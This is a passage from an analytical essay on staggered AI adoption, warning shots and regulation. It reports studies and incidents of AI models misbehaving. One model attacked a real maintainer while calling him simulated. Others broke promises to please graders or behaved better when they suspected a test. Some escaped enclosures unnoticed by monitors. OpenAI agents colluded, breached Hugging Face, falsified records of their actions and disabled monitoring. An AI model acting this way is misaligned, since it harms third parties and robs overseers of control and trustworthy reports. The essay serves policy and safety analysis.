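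Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

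With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would hurt someone. For several of them, the gap between answers and actions was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

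This result is relevant to staged trust because answering a question about right and wrong is a minor use, and a model's good answers did not predict what it would do in a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, and all 15 favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it really was 2026.

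To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, several times each:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
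| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 attacked in none of its 500 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on its attack rate, but the true bound is looser because the runs repeated the same 100 challenges. GPT-5.5 also mostly refrained because it expected an attack to be impractical. OpenAI's next two models in the table, which were more capable, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. A clean record that reflects weakness is a poor reason to promote a system to major uses, because promotion usually gives it more access and power.

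### Training that rewards pleasing a grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model may learn to do the task as intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically, so developers cannot use a record of good behaviour to distinguish them.

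Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what a grader rewards from what company leaders prefer by changing what a model believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

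The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promises about 87% of the time, so its honesty seems to have depended on believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

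The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model that people used. But safety training may not solve the problem, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what its safety graders want will get full marks, leaving training nothing to correct.

Staged adoption could be misleading if an AI system is reward-seeking. People check its work closely in minor uses because they are still deciding whether to trust it, and it will do well under those conditions. Later, its work may become too fast or too complicated for anyone to grade properly. A system that values approval for its own sake will then produce work that looks right whether or not it is. A deceptive system, which seeks approval only to protect some other goal, would pass every early stage but have no reason to go on behaving well once its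 supervisors can no longer affect that goal.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it has become very common. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

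A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for such changes in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal workings, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

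A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line to the instructions stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task.

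Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and always behaves well when it does, but misbehaves half the time when it suspects nothing. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of runs. But it will misbehave in 50% of real uses if nothing about them makes it suspicious. All these numbers except the 96% are invented, but a test result alone could not rule them out.

This uncertainty applies to the most encouraging results from AISI's 100 challenges. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness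 of being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it might attack less if it believed the targets were real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while maintaining that the person was simulated, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated is only weak evidence that it would behave better toward real ones.

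Testers can try to avoid extrapolating from minor uses to major ones by simulating the major use. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed case of research sabotage by four models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. This is better evidence about automated AI research than a model's record in minor uses such as writing letters, however long that record is. But the more important a use is, the harder it is to build a simulation that a capable model would mistake for the real thing.

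### One model in many sectors

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar to one another. Training such a system costs far more than running another copy, so most organisations will use copies or adapted versions of a few models. Those systems are therefore likely to be either all aligned or all misaligned.

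Using the same model in different sectors can help people learn from its faults. If a bank reports a fault, the developer can correct it in a hospital's copy too, but a hidden flaw carries over from one sector to the other just as easily.

Suppose 20 sectors each use a separately developed model, and each model has a 1% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. The chance that at least one sector has a flawed model is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, but it is almost impossible for all 20 models to be flawed. If the sectors share one model, the chance of any flaw falls to 1%, but a flaw would be present in all 20 sectors. The average number of sectors with a flawed model is 0.2 in both cases. With separate models, however, one sector's failure can alert the other 19 while their own systems still work. With a shared model, the flaw may stay hidden in every minor use and then appear in several major ones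 at the same time.

Evidence is mixed on how similar today's models are. Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same failings in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also cite related incidents with models from Meta and Google, and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

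However, models differ greatly in how often they misbehave. Across AISI's 100 challenges, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and its Opus 5.5 in none. On a cheating benchmark that peralice and colleagues are still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5, the next best model, in about 30%. Some of the low rates could be due to models recognising that they were being tested.

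Such large differences mean that flaws are less widely shared than Hubinger's argument might suggest, at least between models. They also mean that one model's good record doesn't carry over to AI in general, or even to the same company's other models. When a developer replaces a model, the count of clean uses should largely restart from zero. A popular chatbot can reach 10,000 uses within minutes, but a system for rare emergencies may get a new model before it handles one emergency.

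### Safety without trust in the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to these problems is control, which means limiting what a model can do, monitoring what it does and letting outsiders check the arrangements. Organisations that do this may not need to know how the model will behave. After its own incident, AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It paused its riskiest security tests until it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

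If a model attempts something harmful in a fraction p of uses, and the safeguards miss a fraction m of those attempts, harm gets through in a fraction p × m of uses. Control aims to make m so small that p hardly matters, rather than relying on clean records in minor uses to show that p is small. Its advantage is that engineers can measure m by attacking their own safeguards, without waiting for a model to misbehave.

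METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes one such trial, in which a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the company's existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

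That advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A monitor has less to read when a model needs to write less. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

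AISI also asked models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Much of the safety in this test came from the model's refusals, but control is supposed to work without relying on the model's good behaviour. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so stronger enclosures do help.

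Several safeguards together can be much better than one, but only if they miss different problems. Companies commonly use one advanced model to monitor another. If the two are similar, as Hubinger expects, the monitor may share the flaw it is meant to catch. Motivated reasoning can also make misbehaviour harder to detect. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

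Outside checks are also at an early stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly based on experience with the company's earlier models, and that monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong. It lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its case. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that they worked only from the company's report, and a review done this way checks a company's reasoning more than its model. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions, and they expect future reviews to have different terms.

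Control works better in some major uses than in others. Google's cooling equipment was an easy case, because operators could see at once if a room was overheating. In AI research, a model needs wide access to be useful, and the harm might be a subtle fault in its successor that nobody would notice for months. A monitor can block a command to delete a database far more easily than it can detect a wrong conclusion drawn from an experiment.

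## Whether early failures lead to action

Staggered arrival should give people more warning shots than sudden arrival. If AI spreads unevenly, weaker systems are used in many places for years before stronger ones reach the most dangerous uses. A weak system that tries to deceive its users will probably do it clumsily, get caught and have little power to do harm.

When more sectors use AI for longer, there are also more chances for a public failure. Suppose each sector that uses AI has a 10% chance per year of a visible failure. If five sectors use AI for four years before the first alignment-critical deployment, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If they use it for only six months, the chance is 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23%.

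Many of these failures would be ordinary malfunctions, like that of Epic's sepsis tool, and people would learn little about misalignment from them. The failures that would change the most minds may come too late. One AI researcher said that an AI taking control of a data centre would convince him of the danger, but a system able to do that might already be hard to stop.

### What a failure needs to change policy

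To lead to action, a failure probably has to surprise people as well as come in time. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but it left drivers across the southeastern United States queuing for petrol, and the White House stepped in. If AI-assisted attacks grow slowly, people may get used to them without ever being shocked.

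People also have to be able to tell that AI was responsible. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Proving that someone had designed a virus with a chatbot's help would be even harder, especially if they had spread the work over several accounts or used a model on their own computer.

The failure then has to turn people against risky AI development, but many failures would do the opposite. After attackers used Claude in a hacking campaign in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Similarly, a pandemic would be a reason to spend more on AI that designs vaccines.

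Finally, someone needs to have a workable response ready. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when an undeniable problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide, and that they rarely do so for long. Officials in a hurry tend to adopt whatever proposal is already available.

### Which disasters led to international agreements

Chernobyl led to treaties faster than almost any other disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, which forced the Soviet government to admit the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The fallout had crossed many borders, and its source was clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and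 treaty lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War accepted.

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their safety. The accident harmed no other country and produced no treaty, but operators around the world copied the institute after Chernobyl. A small failure can therefore prepare the response to a later, larger one. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 similarly led first to a hotline between Moscow and Washington and a limited ban on nuclear tests, and only years later to wider arms treaties.

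In 1974 chemists warned that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. Researchers discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the United Nations had a framework for the negotiations, and DuPont, a leading producer of the gases, had developed profitable substitutes.

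COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these, but the response was weaker. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

These cases suggest that whether a failure leads to action depends less on the amount of harm than on whether the harm crosses borders, its cause is undisputed and an institution is ready to act. The evidence is thin because there are few cases and these conditions tended to occur together. AI starts from a worse position than nuclear power did in 1986. It has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency trusted by both the United States and China, and each government sees an advantage in being ahead.

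### Why people can draw different conclusions

The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2023 that people infer, rather than observe, that an event is a warning shot. That February, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some users, and many people found it funny. Gwern compared them to adults who can laugh at a small child's heartless remark because they know that children almost always grow up to be decent. Parents whose child has a severe developmental disorder might find the same remark chilling. Nobody has comparable grounds for expecting AI systems to grow out of bad behaviour, so whether Bing's threats were a warning depended on what people already believed about AI.

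Something similar happened with the Turing test. For decades people expected that a machine passing for human in conversation would be momentous. When chatbots began to pass versions of the test, experts argued about whether those versions were strict enough, and the public got used to talking to machines.

In a forecasting study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked how various events would change their estimates. The sceptics gave AI about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They said they would raise this to 0.25% if a series of AI failures had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

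The first change is sizeable in relative terms, since it multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Someone who started at 10% and treated the same disaster as equally strong evidence would move to about 22%, which is enough to change most people's view of what governments should do. The sceptics would still be at 1 in 400. Some of them may also have moved only slightly because they expected society to respond strongly enough to lower the remaining risk, rather than because they were indifferent. The disasters were imaginary, so the study shows what people expect to think, which may differ from what they would think after 100,000 deaths.

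### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested several models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their problems were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July one agent with an impossible problem left a message in a software store the agents shared. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

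Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of the problems. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Agents also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained falsifications, all small.

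METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to the conclusions.

The damage was modest. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, KQED reported.

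The incident was caused mainly by a powerful research model that OpenAI had never released. The model was working inside an AI company, close to where automated AI research would take place. Staggered arrival is supposed to provide a different kind of warning, in which a weaker system fails first in a shop or an office and developers have years to prepare, but OpenAI had no such warning.

### What followed

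OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, soon called for mandatory safety tests, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, according to The National (2026). The following week, Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate, in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington at the time to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

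On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data. On 26 August the company published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the incident a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

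In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned one too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of a federal AI safety law before the November election might be remote. Late that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

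Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

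In the suit, Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, but Bonta's request for binding orders to change the company's practices probably matters more.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that companies could easily game this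 measure, but he offered to collaborate.

### What the break-in caused

The break-in clearly caused some of these events. The letters to OpenAI and the lawsuit are about the incident. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the aftermath, reports that the break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar cases. OpenAI also gives the incident as a reason for its new safeguards, but says it was separately responding to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, so it might have tightened some rules anyway.

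The channel between the United States and China is a much weaker case. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither passage mentions Hugging Face. Both refer to the "next exchange" on AI, which suggests that talks had already begun. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so the channel may have been part of a wider effort to reduce tension. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. The break-in added to calls for regulation in the weeks before the summit and could have made agreement easier, but the public record does not establish a link.

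It is unclear how much the break-in influenced the November proposal. In August OpenAI had already written of "pacing capabilities when needed" so that safeguards could keep up, which connects the idea to the break-in. But AI improved a great deal in the three months between the two statements, and Altman and Brockman might have made a similar proposal without any incident.

### Why this failure got attention

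Several earlier incidents had drawn little response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July break-in stood out partly because it was a good story and partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. Anthropic had reported the April escape deep inside a 244-page document, and lesser-known security firms had supplied the details of the Mexican case.

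Differences between the incidents also matter. Humans were behind the Chinese and Mexican attacks, so people could blame them instead of the AI. No human ordered the July attack, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which takes unusual skill. It was also unusually clear whose models were responsible, but only because OpenAI admitted they were its own. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew this.

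OpenAI could respond quickly because it already had much of the solution. Before the incident, it used monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Congress had no comparable measure that both parties supported and that was ready for a vote.

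### One sector's problem or a general warning?

People at first saw the break-in mainly as a computer security problem. OpenAI did too, as it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and only later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven the attack. A security team that treats an escape as misalignment, rather than only as a security failure, will ask why the agents tried to get out as well as strengthening containment.

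OpenAI's analysis suggests that one cause was agents persisting with tasks they seemed unable to solve, which could happen in almost any sector. For 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, no OpenAI model had found a solution before the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried more extreme methods the longer they worked. The UK institute's incident that month also involved a task with no apparent solution. An agent that can't settle an insurance claim or fill a hospital rota within the rules might behave similarly.

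Some journalists did make this connection. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Axios listed utilities, hospitals and financial firms among those at risk, though it was warning them about attacks from outside rather than about their own agents behaving like OpenAI's. But the officials who responded most visibly were responsible for cybersecurity, consumer protection or disasters. The strike on the school in Minab raised a separate debate about intelligence and the conduct of war.

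Other sectors are more likely to learn from a failure if investigators identify its cause as well as the damage. METR has called for independent investigations that trace an agent's misbehaviour to its training and assess whether the developer's remedy would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Do repeated small failures make people complacent?

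People who see frequent failures can come to accept them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, managers became more confident that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers who feared that cold weather would make the seals fail had to prove that flying was unsafe, and they could not.

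Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find similar habits before Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They identify four causes: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, internal divisions that stop information from spreading, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

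At least two of these seem to have contributed to the break-in. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the software store, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board, so the tests resumed, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

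Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, so their cases show how complacency can develop but not how often it does. Small failures can also make people more careful, as they did with electrical wiring and aircraft. Which happens may depend on whether someone has to report and investigate each failure.

A run of harmless failures is weak evidence that the next will be harmless too. If none of 80 incidents was a disaster, the chance of disaster per incident could still be as high as about 3.8%, or roughly one in 27, at 95% confidence (using the rule of three, 3/n). The true risk may be far lower, but it could also rise as the models improve.

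Stronger systems may also produce fewer visible warnings. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and METR found that they seldom tried to deceive people. Agents that tried as hard to hide their actions from their supervisors as these did to fool the scorer might leave nothing for investigators to find.

### How long responses take

Past cases give a rough range for R, the response time in the lead-time formula:

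| Failure or discovery | Response | Approximate R |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escape, May 2026 | New company safeguards, August 2026 | 3 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry safety institute, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Revised international health rules, 2005 | 2 years |
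| COVID-19, early 2020 | Pandemic agreement, 2025 | 5 years |

Most of these figures are too low because they end when someone adopted a rule or founded an institution, rather than when people became safer. The ozone figure would be 13 years if counted from the chemists' warning in 1974. OpenAI's response was also unfinished in August, with some of its work still needing upgrades. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

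Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate for one company to change its own practices, and two to five years for a new law or treaty. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If AI fully automates research at the end of that year, the break-in came about 1.5 years before:

- Company safeguards: L = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 year
- A fast law or treaty: L = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 years
- A slow law or treaty: L = 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 years

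If full automation comes at the start of 2035 instead, the gap is 8.5 years, and even the slow treaty arrives 3.5 years before full automation. All of these responses are late for the AI agents that already help train new models.

The estimate for company safeguards is also optimistic because it covers only the company that had the failure. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Unless those developers learn from OpenAI's mistake, the industry as a whole will take as long to respond as its slowest developer.

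## Whether regulators learn in one sector in time for the next

Regulators can use a lesson from one sector to protect people in another only if they turn it into effective rules before AI arrives there. Economists have worked out when it is worth holding a technology back while evidence accumulates. For past technologies, effective rules have taken anywhere from a few weeks to 36 years.

### A model of gradual adoption

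Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one such as AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and at first nobody knows whether it will. A disaster damages every sector that has switched, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

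In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, the average wait is 20 years, and half of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. After t years without one, the remaining chance is

μ(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

A sector should switch when its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds its expected yearly loss. That loss is the chance that a disaster strikes that year, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the damage from being stuck. At first the gain is small and the risk is high, so every sector should wait. Later, the sectors with the least potential damage should switch first.

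Adoption then speeds up because expected damage is the probability of damage multiplied by its size. Each time the probability halves, society can accept roughly twice the potential damage. One halving might open up sectors with potential damage between 1 and 2 units, and the next might open up those between 2 and 4, a range twice as wide. If sectors are spread evenly by potential damage, the second halving opens up about twice as many as the first.

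With their numbers, the best share of sectors to have switched, if no disaster has happened yet, is:

| Year | Remaining chance of disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

A faster-growing technology should start spreading sooner, because it becomes clearly better than the old one sooner, but it should take longer to reach every sector. Its potential damage also grows faster, and more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. This result holds only in sectors where a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. In other sectors, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

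The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. If the technology improves faster than the model's discount rate of 4% a year, the total benefit becomes infinite, so the model can't determine how quickly to adopt a technology that improves as fast as AI has recently.

### Why one rule for all sectors is not enough

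Unregulated firms switch to AI too early because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. They may also switch in the wrong order. Suppose a disaster would do damage of 4 in social media, of which the platforms would bear 1.2, and damage of 2 in banking, of which the banks would bear 1.8. It would be better for society if the banks switched first, but the platforms will, because they have less to lose. A uniform tax on AI delays both sectors, but the platforms still switch first.

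Taxing each sector for the expected harm its firms ignore would correct the order in which sectors adopt AI, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector to set the taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder policy, which lets the less dangerous sectors choose whether to adopt and bars the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. A single tax rate for all sectors can be enough if the sectors where firms have most to lose are also the ones where society has most to lose. AI companies and armies don't meet that condition, since much of the harm from their mistakes would fall on other people.

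A charge on AI in one sector can have unexpected effects in another. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work to their own aims. In its two-sector example, more AI in consumer devices makes software relatively scarce, which raises the price of software and leads the agents in software firms to do more useful work. A small government charge on AI raises human welfare if it falls on one sector and lowers welfare if it falls on the other.

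### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn only as time passes, so they would discover a disaster just as quickly if no sector used AI as if every sector did. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of staggered arrival hope for, which is that regulators can apply lessons from the early sectors to the later ones. In the model, going slowly helps only because fewer sectors are exposed if a disaster comes.

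*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a model in which wider use of AI makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 26% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Over one period alone, it isn't worth using, because the expected net benefit is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04. But using it everywhere would reveal whether the harm is real.

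If people can stop using AI, they will continue only if it proves harmless. With the second period weighted at 90% of the first, the expected total from trying AI everywhere at once is −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.63, so they should do that. If they can't stop, the expected total from trying it everywhere is −0.08. They then do best by using it at about 47% of full scale, which has an expected total of 0.12. This gives them a fair chance of finding the harm and limits what they would be stuck with.

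It makes sense to experiment with AI in uses that people can abandon. Alignment-critical uses often don't allow this, because a failure there could be irreversible. Evidence about them has to come from laboratories or safer sectors, and it helps only if it also applies to the alignment-critical uses. Gans thinks laboratory tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI.

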